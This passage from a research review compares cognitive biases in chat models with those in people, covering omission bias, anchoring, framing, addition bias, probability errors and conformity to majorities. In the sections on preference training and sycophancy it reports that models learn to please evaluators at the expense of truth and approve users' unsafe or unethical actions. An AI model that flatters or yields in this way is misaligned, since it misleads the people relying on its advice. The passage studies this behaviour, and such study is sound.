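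Prompting the models to reason also changed the results. When they reasoned step by step before answering, double inaction fell from 30% to 14% on average, while double action rose from 6% to 14%. The average lean towards inaction disappeared, although 28% of the answer pairs were still inconsistent. Two other prompts made the models give a tentative answer before thinking further. Double inaction rose to 40% when they then had to argue against that answer, and to 57% when they had to imagine the reversed situation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early may use its later reasoning to justify that choice.

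Because neither Huang nor Lee and colleagues recruited human participants, the claim that models show *more* omission bias than people still rests mainly on the original matched samples and on 2024 models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a 2026 paper, tested ChatGPT and Claude on dilemmas from earlier human studies, with mixed results. The models avoided direct harm more than people did in some dilemmas, but they also often judged inaction to be immoral.

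Rewording a question can reverse a chat model's moral advice. This is the best-supported part of the original finding, because newer models do it too, sometimes to an extreme degree. Many models, though not all, also favor inaction, but the size of this bias is uncertain in questions where answering "no" also means not acting. A general preference for rejecting proposals has the least support of the three, because the largest "no" biases in Huang's tests came from the word "no" itself and its position.

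### How chat training could create the bias

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the base version showed neither a strong omission bias nor a strong "no" bias, while the chat version showed both. Centaur, the version trained further on psychology experiments, showed neither bias, so further training does not cause them by itself. On this evidence, the biases depend on what the training rewards.

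The result is a problem for the textbook explanation, at least for omission bias, because the base model's training text almost certainly included descriptions of the bias. The explanation could still hold if the base model has this knowledge but does not apply it, because it has not learned to treat a prompt as a question that calls for a considered answer.

Preference training, the stage in which people compare replies, could favour inaction in several ways. Advice to report an employer or help a relative die can go badly wrong, so raters may see advice to wait as safer. Raters may also prefer to hear what they already believe. Oh and Demberg describe how such training has led models to please evaluators at the expense of the truth. According to 404 Media, the Reddit problems were phrased like "Am I the asshole for doing X?" and "Am I the asshole if I don't do X?" The agreeable answer to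 both is "no". Finally, raters may prefer answers that sound familiar, which would strengthen the already most typical answers.

These preferences have different effects on a model's probabilities. In the standard form of RLHF, the training rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two answers, and raters add a bonus of α × ln p₀(y) for familiarity. The log-odds then change from L₀ to

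L = (1 + α/β) × L₀ + Δr/β

where Δr is the difference between the two answers' other rewards. A taste for familiar answers multiplies the existing log-odds, while a taste for caution adds a constant. Multiplying by five, as in the earlier example of sharpened choices, turns a 55% chance of recommending inaction into 73% and a 45% chance into 27%. Adding 2 instead raises them to 90% and 86%.

If the base version of Llama had no overall lean towards inaction, a preference for familiar answers would mostly have made its answers more extreme in both directions. The added constant better fits a bias that appears only after chat training. In that case, although the chat model has more omission bias than people, "amplified" is slightly misleading, because the training would have created the bias rather than enlarged a human one that the base model had learned.

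However, rewards for caution do not obviously explain why a model would prefer the last option printed, which accounted for nearly half of Haiku's bias in the one-word test. They also do not explain why model size mattered so much in the tests by Lee and colleagues. In all three families they compared, the larger of two chat models showed less double inaction, with the rate falling from 49% to 11% between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Lee and colleagues do not treat this as a general law, since the training of the larger and smaller models may also have differed.

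The base model may also appear unbiased because base models usually give more varied answers, which can hide a real pull. In Huang's formula, a wording pull of m = 0.2 in a balanced dilemma produces a gap of 46 points when answers vary little (s = 0.2), but only 10 points when they vary more (s = 1). Chat training could therefore make a bias visible by making answers less varied, without changing the pull. Centaur can't show which explanation is right, because it learned from human choices, which are noisy too. Estimating m and s separately for the base and chat versions would show whether the pull, the variability or both changed.

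### Other biases before and after tuning

Chat training plays a smaller role in other comparisons of base and tuned models. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak and colleagues tested three biases in the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families: the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive; the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure gains; and belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument when its conclusion sounds true. The biases were generally stronger in the tuned models.

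This study also helps separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. Flan-T5, one of the models with stronger biases, had gone through instruction tuning but not RLHF, so instruction tuning can strengthen at least some biases without rewards from human raters. The Llama comparison cannot separate the two effects, because the chat version had gone through both kinds of training.

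Itzhak and colleagues then studied where the differences between models' biases come from. For *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), they measured more than 30 biases and tuned the same base models several times with different random seeds to see how much the biases varied by chance. They also swapped the instruction data between models. Models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared only their tuning data, which suggests that the base model influences these biases more than the tuning data does.

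The two papers are compatible, since instruction tuning may strengthen biases while the original training largely determines which ones a model has. But the swap involved only instruction data, so it provides little evidence about RLHF. It also compared whole patterns of biases, so a single bias such as the preference for inaction could still come mostly from later training.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, found signs of a bias that does not need chat training. People show it too. When they learn the value of options by trial and error, they tend to remember how each option compared with the ones offered alongside it, as well as what it paid. For example, they may prefer a slot machine that paid $18, usually more than the machine it was paired with, to one that paid $20, usually less than the machine it was paired with.

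The researchers adapted five such tasks from human studies for four chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and ran them 1,200 times in total. The models first chose between machines within fixed groups and saw the payouts, then chose between machines from different groups without feedback. In one task, a player who always picked the better machine would have chosen the locally superior one 62.5% of the time. The models chose it 72% of the time when the prompt only listed past payouts, and 93% when it also compared them explicitly.

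Those comparisons raised the models' accuracy within the original groups from 75% to 82%, averaged over the five tasks, but lowered their accuracy on the new pairings from 77% to 73%. Human studies have found a similar trade-off. Hayes and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of relative values in the internal activations of a base model. Chat training cannot have produced them, because a base model has had none, but it may still affect how strongly relative values influence choices.

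The contrast between this kind of bias and omission bias may be due to what the prompt contains. The models learn relative values from the payouts in the context window, and explicit comparisons make this easier. A moral dilemma includes no past results to learn from, so the model has to rely on its existing tendencies about what to recommend, which chat training is meant to change.

None of these studies separates the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF on omission bias itself. The OLMo-2 models could be used to do so, since every training stage is public. Testing the model from each stage on dilemmas in all four forms of the roommate example would show when the preference for inaction appears and when the bias toward answering "no" does. If raters' caution causes the preference for inaction, it should grow mainly in the preference-training stages. If it is already present after instruction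 tuning, the example replies used in that tuning are a more likely source.

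## Anchoring and framing

Chat models' moral advice can depend on where the word "no" appears in a prompt. An irrelevant number (an anchor) or a change in how the prompt describes an outcome (framing) can also sway a model. Psychologists have measured both effects in people for decades. Models do not consistently exaggerate them. Some models follow an anchor almost completely while others barely react to it, and on several well-known reasoning problems models make fewer errors than people.

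### The anchoring index

The anchoring index shows how far estimates move compared with the anchors:

index = (E_high − E_low) / (A_high − A_low)

The anchoring index is (E_high − E_low) / (A_high − A_low), where A_high and A_low are the two anchors and E_high and E_low are the average (or median) estimates that follow them. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The index uses the raw shift in estimates, so a small spread between answers cannot inflate it as it can Cohen's d.

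Suppose someone mixes their own estimate x with the anchor A and gives the anchor a weight of w, so that E = (1 − w)x + wA. The index then equals w. Under this model, the people in the 1974 experiment gave the wheel's number a weight of 36%.

Whether that is a mistake depends on where the number comes from. A wheel of fortune deserves no weight, but a number from an informed source deserves some. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is

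w = σ²_own / (σ²_own + σ²_source)

where each σ is the typical size of the error. If a person's own estimates are typically off by 10 points and the source's by 20, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2. An index of 0.2 would therefore be a bias after a spin of the wheel and the ideal response to this source.

### Random numbers

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring in the output probabilities of six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. It computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average, instead of sampling answers. The questions resembled the one from 1974 but asked about other groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, because the models might have memorised the original.

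Anchors of 10 and 65 moved the models' estimates by a median of 7.17 percentage points, which gives an anchoring index of 0.13. The shift was much larger for some models and questions. Other pairs of anchors 55 points apart also mostly moved the estimates in the expected direction, so the effect did not depend on the famous pair of 10 and 65.

The human figure comes from a single question, and Valencia-Clavijo treats it only as context. People's medians and a model's weighted average can also differ even if the anchor's pull on a typical answer is the same. For example, if a model puts 20% of the probability on the anchor and spreads the rest evenly over all the answers, changing the anchor by 55 points moves its most likely answer by 55 points but its average by only 11.

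*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes fast decisions for other software and returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. In the human study that inspired the test, legal professionals threw two dice before deciding on a sentence for shoplifting. Jev instead read a single statement giving the sum of two dice, then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months.

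| | Anchors | Shift in estimate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, UN question | 10 and 65 | 20 points | 0.36 |
| Six small models, similar questions | 10 and 65 | 7.17 points | 0.13 |
| People, dice and sentencing | 3 and 9 | 2.53 months | 0.42 |
| Jev, dice and sentencing | 3 and 9 | 0.30 months | 0.05 |

Jev's shift was about an eighth the size of the human shift. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since throwing dice is more striking than reading about a throw. Jev's probabilities were also spread widely over the scale, which keeps the weighted average near the middle.

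Other models follow random numbers much more closely. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Because the answers ranged from small to very large quantities, the index used logarithms:

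index = ln(E_high / E_low) / ln(A_high / A_low)

The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. With random numbers, the index was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, meaning its estimates after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times those after the low one. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the index was 0.039, a difference of about 3%. The medians from 1974 give an index of 0.31. Qwen3-8B therefore plausibly exaggerates anchoring, but Jhang did not test people, who might also follow anchors this close to the truth more readily than they followed the wheel.

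Two of the newest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, had small anchoring indices for random numbers. This is partly because models already know some of the answers. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for those two models. A model that can recall a fact has little need for an anchor, whether the anchor comes from a random number generator or a reference book.

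Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence followed it even when their unanchored answers were accurate. This fits the weighting formula if the weight on the anchor depends on how strongly a model favours its own answer.

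### Hints and opening offers

Anchors can still influence stronger models. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with numerical hints. They tried several prompts meant to remove the hints' influence, including step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to ignore the hint and a request to reflect on the answer. None clearly reduced the anchoring.

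Showing GPT-4 a high and a low anchor together reduced anchoring somewhat. The anchors in that test were hints from supposed experts, which deserve some weight, so not all of their influence was bias. Showing both anchors balances one against the other rather than making the model ignore them, so it works best when the truth lies between them.

In later tests, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer, showed less anchoring. Jhang cites a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues that found this in price negotiations. On the SynAnchors benchmark, which covered 11 models, both reasoning models and larger models showed less anchoring. However, an opening offer is evidence of what the other side hopes to get, so less anchoring in a negotiation is an improvement only if the model was giving the offer too much weight before.

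### The disease problem

Framing effects are usually measured by the change in the share of people who choose an option, because they have no natural scale like the distance between two anchors. In the disease problem, the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the text described deaths (losses) instead of lives saved (gains). Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev this problem and an edited version with the same structure. They ran each wording 500 times, with the options in reverse order in half of the runs.

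| | Certain option, gains | Certain option, losses | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, choices (1981) | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Jev, choices, original problem | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| Jev, choices, edited problem | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Jev, probabilities, original problem | about 95% | about 61% | 34 points |
| Jev, probabilities, edited problem | about 69% | about 79% | −11 points |

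Framing has almost no effect on Jev's choices, but it does change the probabilities behind them. Jev always selects the more probable option, so that option's probability can fall from 95% to 61% without changing the choice. A chat model that samples its answers from the same probabilities would show a framing effect of 34 points, about two thirds of the human effect. Researchers who compare models with people therefore need to report whether they measured top choices or probabilities.

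Describing the outcomes as losses also raised the probability of choosing the gamble in the famous version of the problem, as textbooks say it should, but lowered it in the edited version. This supports the textbook explanation, and digital twins similarly showed a default effect only in a classic experiment. But one edited problem is a small sample, and some other feature of its wording may have caused the reversal.

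Results also vary for chat models. GPT-4o with personas matched the human pattern on the disease problem, while the older text-davinci-003 showed no effect on the question about travelling for a discount.

### Adding instead of removing

A change of one word can have a larger effect on a model than on people. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) tested people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for addition bias, the tendency to solve a problem by adding something even when removing something would work as well or better. The people and the models did the same two tasks: making a pattern on a four-by-four grid symmetrical by filling or emptying squares, and revising the summary of a news article.

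In the first study, 57.0% of people's solutions and 70.7% of GPT-4's added more than they removed. In the second, the figures were 54.2% for people and 96.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers also varied whether removing took less work than adding. The table shows the percentage of solutions that added.

| | Grid, equal work | Grid, removing is easier | Summary, equal work | Summary, removing is easier |
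|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first study | 66 | 29 | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 69 | 78 | 91 |
| People, second study | 69 | 40 | 63 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 96 | 99 | 94 |

People added less when removing was easier, while GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o adjusted only slightly in the summary task and not at all on the grid. Low spread cannot explain this, because a model that just made the human majority answer more extreme would have removed squares nearly every time in the second column, where most people removed them.

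Only 8 of GPT-4's 340 solutions to the grid task were correct, which explains some of its results. When GPT-4o drew the finished grid, 61% to 73% of its solutions were correct, depending on the condition. Among correct solutions, 95% of GPT-4o's and 47% of people's were additive, so errors are not the main cause of GPT-4o's bias.

The researchers also replaced a neutral verb such as "edit" or "change" with "improve". In the summary task, this raised GPT-4's share of additive solutions from 76% to 96%, while the human share rose from 65% to 73%, a difference that chance could explain. In the second study, the human share rose more in percentage points, from 48% to 63%, compared with 93% to 99.6% for GPT-4o, whose share could rise by at most 7 points. In log-odds, GPT-4o's share rose more, by about 3.0 compared with 0.6 for people, although the GPT-4o figure is imprecise because it depends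 on a single subtractive answer among 270.

Uhler and colleagues suspect that the exaggerated bias comes from ordinary language. Words for increases are more common in English than words for decreases, and verbs of improvement tend to appear near words about adding. If they are right, a model can acquire the bias even if its training data doesn't describe any experiment on it.

### Benchmarks of many biases

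*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such biases are by testing 20 models for 30 of them, using 30,000 pairs of management decisions. In an anchoring pair, a marketing manager must choose what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version asks only for the share, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than, say, 87%. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

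*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers matched the bias. Larger models were usually less biased, and adding detail to the prompt reduced most of the biases. One framing question offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% death rate and a worse one with an 83% success rate. On the framing questions, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer 74% of the time, while its larger Phi-4 did so 18% of the time.

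Neither benchmark included a human sample, so they show that models have these biases but not that the biases are larger than in people. The second benchmark also counts biased answers without comparing each question with a neutral version, and some of those answers are defensible. In one example, the model has to pick which of two people is the therapist, one in overalls or one in dress trousers. The benchmark treats picking the person in dress trousers as a bias, even though clothes are some evidence of a person's job.

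### Where people make more errors

The conjunction rule states that two things together cannot be more likely than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In the best-known test of this rule, people read about Linda, whose description fits the stereotype of a feminist. They tend to rate "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

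*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5's judgements about political events with a large set of human judgements, using personas that matched the human participants. According to Jhang, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people. People sometimes rated a combination as more likely than both of its parts, but GPT-5 never did. The probabilities GPT-5 gave for an event and its opposite also added up to almost exactly 100%, as they should.

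GPT-5's answers varied little, which may have helped it here. Imannezhad and colleagues describe a theory in which people's underlying beliefs obey the rules of probability but random noise distorts the numbers they report. For example, a person's true beliefs might be 40% for B and 35% for A and B together. If each reported number has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the person will rate A and B together as more likely than B 36% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, this happens only 4% of the time. The low variation that inflates Cohen's d can therefore also make a model look more rational in studies that count rule violations. Because GPT-5's other answers were so consistent, noise is a less likely explanation for the errors it still made.

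Newer models also do well on problems they cannot have memorised. Jhang wrote new personal descriptions in the style of the Linda problem. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its higher reasoning setting) rated the combination as less likely than the less likely of its parts, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. They may still have violated the rule on individual items.

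The models in that study also handled base rates almost perfectly. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

People often neglect the 1% and give a much higher answer, but all six model configurations came close to the correct figure on such problems.

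People who know how something turned out tend to overstate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias, but some models erred in the opposite direction. Jhang told models the outcome of a situation, instructed them to set it aside and asked how likely it had seemed from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than they did without knowing the outcome. The instruction may have made them overcorrect, and Claude in particular gave higher probabilities without it.

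Following rules more closely is not always an advantage. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models and a matched human sample 11 tasks about two possible causes of one effect. Most models' reasoning was more rule-like than that of people, who seemed to allow for causes the text did not mention, which is often sensible outside the laboratory. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make a similar point about framing. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may have chosen those words with the alternatives in mind, so a patient who responds to them isn't necessarily being irrational.

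### Why a famous puzzle can go either way

Jev's results on two famous problems look contradictory. On the disease problem, its probabilities shifted in the same direction as people's choices, but on the conjunction problem, it answered correctly in all 500 runs. However, it answered incorrectly in all 500 runs of an edited conjunction problem that tested the same rule, with an average confidence of about 95%.

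The textbook explanation can account for both results, because books treat the two problems differently. The conjunction problem is a single question with a right answer, which a text that discusses it will normally explain. In the disease problem, saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving everyone are both reasonable choices, and the inconsistency appears only when one compares the two wordings. A text can therefore report only which option most people preferred under each wording. A model that draws on these descriptions would give the correct answer to the conjunction problem and the answer most people prefer to each wording of the disease problem.

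Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found the same division in a broader comparison, *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 six classic questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. One preference question gives the reader $1,000 and offers a choice between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Its counterpart gives the reader $2,000 and offers a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

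On the preference questions, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, which have correct answers, more advanced models were more often right. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power help models answer belief questions correctly.

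A model can still get a problem wrong when the correct answer is in the literature. GPT-3 made the classic mistake on the Linda problem, even though its training text almost certainly included explanations of it. The description of Linda strongly suggests the wrong answer, and an early model may have followed that cue where later models follow the explanation or apply the rule. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023, cited by Imperatrice and colleagues) similarly found that ChatGPT made far fewer errors than earlier models on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

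To see whether the one edited conjunction problem was unusual, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more and ran each 500 times. Jev broke the rule in 54% of the responses. It was always right on eleven of the problems and always wrong on nine, and on two it went from always wrong to always right when the order of the answers changed. These results would be surprising from a model that had learned the rule, but they don't show a consistent human-like bias either.

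Some of Jev's other results did not depend on how well known the test was. It answered the six original trick questions and three adapted ones correctly every time. It also refused every time to put more money into a failing project, in both the classic and edited versions. Money already spent still raised the probability of investing by about 6 points in the classic version and 9 in the edited one, so familiarity did not produce that bias.

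The role assigned in the prompt seems to matter less than the type of question. GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule far less often than people did, even when given personas matching those people. Similarly, the people GPT-4 simulated knew the melting point of aluminium. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, the models' answers became only modestly more rational.

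### Reasoning step by step

Step-by-step reasoning helps most when a calculation or rule leads to the answer. Jhang hid base-rate problems in short stories, which made them harder than versions with clearly stated numbers. GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by an average of 10.9 points when it answered directly and 6.4 points when the prompt told it to work through the update explicitly. This was a pilot with four problems per condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

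*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) found a similar divide between types of task. It compared 1,521 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 507 from people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on a deduction task with clear rules but made human-like errors on tasks that invite a mental shortcut. The size of the difference varied by language and model.

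Anchoring is harder to correct by reasoning because no calculation shows how much of an estimate came from the anchor. This may be why the prompts Lou and Sun tried did not work. Reasoning models may do better because they can first recall relevant facts, which would reduce the anchor's influence. They also differ from older models in size and knowledge, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A fairer test would run one model on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off.

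Warning a model about bias can make its answers less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. All three chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance, and prompts that warned against this greatly reduced it. For judgement biases, a group that includes anchoring, similar prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. A model can follow an instruction to ignore the order of the options, but telling it "do not be biased by earlier examples" doesn't give it a better way to reach an estimate.

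A remedy that reduces anchoring in one model can increase it in another. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, hoping that considering several possibilities would weaken the anchor. The anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b.

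## Conformity to a majority

Other people's answers can sway a model much as an anchor does, but models do not consistently exaggerate this effect either. In a recent text version of the classic experiment, most models followed a wrong majority less often than people do, and some small models followed it more often.

### Asch's line experiments

Asch's subjects had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. About seven people working for him answered aloud, most of them before the subject, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these rounds. Studies of language models usually cite about 32%, from an earlier version of the experiment.

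Later human results are similar or somewhat lower. The average across 44 close replications was 25%. Franzen and Mader found 33% in their own replication with 210 people, and 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers.

Asch also varied the group's size and answers. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), conformity reached full strength with a majority of only three and fell to about 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer.

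About two thirds of the answers in these experiments were therefore correct despite the pressure. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its findings, argues that accounts of Asch's work usually stress the conformity and leave out the independence. If models copied those accounts, they would probably conform at least as often as people do, and stop conforming when somebody else dissents.

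### Models facing a wrong majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested both predictions on 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's task with lines made of equals signs. Each model first answered alone. When it was right, the researchers asked again in a new prompt that showed seven other participants giving the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when the prompt told them to reason first.

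The study had no human participants, so the only human figure for comparison is Asch's 32%. Five of the 12 models exceeded it on the line task, all of them small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models with up to 4 billion parameters solved only 48% of the items alone, when guessing would give 33%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, more than half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. When these models conformed, they may therefore often have been giving up a guess, whereas Asch's participants were denying what they could plainly see.

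The next table shows what happened when some of the seven participants gave the correct answer. The model figures are averages over eight tasks.

| Correct participants | People (Asch) | Models up to 4 billion | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
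| 4 | | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One ally freed most of Asch's subjects from the group's influence but made little difference to the models. The smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until it had almost lost its majority. This result counts against the textbook explanation, since descriptions of Asch's work commonly include the effect of an ally. But the models may not have connected a list of letters with Asch's experiment.

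### Group size, difficulty and confidence

Larger majorities generally influence models more, but the pattern is less regular than in people. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, placed a model among six other agents discussing reasoning problems. In one discussion format, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. In another format, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's rate from 30.0% to 39.9%.

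Newer models conform too, at least when the majority's answer is plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill in a missing word. Each model answered 100 times alone to show which words it tended to use. It then chose between options, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a word the model chose less often. The raw effect of the group is the change in that word's share of the answers.

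When the group picked another word that the model often used itself, the model shifted towards that word by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten. Most of that increase had appeared by five participants. Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least towards these words (33 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash most (73 points). For words the model had never used, the shift with ten participants was 30 points if the meaning was close to its favourite word, 24 if it was less close and zero if it was very different.

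These figures can't be compared with Asch's 32%. Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so a switch was often from one good answer to another. The study also had no human sample.

Difficulty has a similar effect to plausibility. Soffer and colleagues found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that other models found hardest. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence directly by asking seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times. A user then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched to it 5.5% of the time if its earlier answers had all been the same and 21.9% if they had varied. On medical diagnosis, the rates were nearly equal, at 16.6% and 18.1%. These rates include switches from one wrong answer to another. The study did not test people.

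### Three reasons for the same switch

A model that adopts somebody else's answer may be treating it as evidence. It may also be agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, or repeating text from its context window, as may have happened with the essays about Putin. Psychologists make a related distinction in people between informational influence, which comes from the wish to be right, and normative influence, which comes from the wish to be accepted.

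Following others is often sensible. Suppose there are two possible answers, n people all choose the same one, and each is right with probability q, independently of the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of their answer = log-odds before + n × ln(q / (1 − q))

When three people who are each right two times out of three agree on an answer, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is correct by 2³ = 8. An answer that seemed 20% likely rises to 67%, but one that seemed 0.1% likely rises only to 0.8%. A reasonable reader therefore follows a majority more often on hard questions and ignores it when its answer is absurd.

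Copying and sycophancy could produce the same pattern. If each repetition of an answer in the prompt adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, the probability of a plausible answer rises a lot, while that of an absurd one hardly changes. The lack of a shift towards words with very different meanings therefore does not rule out copying.

Guo and colleagues' method has the same problem. They call a switch "pure sycophancy" if the model's earlier answers were all the same, and reason that sycophancy alone would not depend on confidence. But even a fixed push towards the user's suggestion would change uncertain answers more often than certain ones. Identical answers also do not prove that the model knows the answer, since chat models can give the same answer fifty times even on matters of opinion. *BASIL* (2025) raises the related difficulty that a prompt designed to provoke sycophancy may also give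 the model valid evidence.

Sycophancy is still a serious rival explanation, because chat training can reward agreeable replies. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models under repeated pressure from a user and found that chat training made them yield more. Larger models and reasoning models yielded less. Prompting the model to take a third person's perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates.

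*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. So models may exaggerate agreement with the person they are talking to without exaggerating conformity to a group.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A direct test would use questions that a model reliably answers correctly, keep the same wrong answer in every prompt, and change one fact about where that answer came from. The table shows the change in switching rate that each explanation predicts.

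| Change to the prompt | Evidence | Agreeing with the user | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other participants answered at random | Falls | No change | No change |
| One participant gave the answer seven times, instead of seven participants once each | Falls | No change | No change |
| The user prefers the answer but admits to guessing | Little change | Rises | Little change |

The third change needs a control prompt in which the user mentions the answer equally often without preferring it. Jhang's anchoring study applied the logic of the first change by attributing the same number to either a random generator or a reliable source. None of the conformity studies described here made all three changes, but several ran part of such a test.

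Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked models whether a group should display apples or bananas in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a preference and quoted other group members who preferred the opposite fruit. Four of six models gave in more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 did not, but it gave in much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations.

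The quoted opinions were the same in public and in private, so neither evidence about the fruit nor copying can easily explain the difference. The models may have been reproducing a tendency to seek approval. They may also have learned from descriptions of human behaviour that people conform more in public, which would be a form of the textbook explanation. In a separate comparison, five of the six models followed the others more when the others had already seen the room, as the evidence explanation predicts. Bito and colleagues did not run the vote with people.

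Group labels provide another partial test. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to Group Blue. The models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time if the others were also in Group Blue, but only 4.2% if they were in Group Green. The colours gave no indication of who was likely to be right, and the others gave the same answers in both cases, so the difference is also hard to explain by either evidence or copying.

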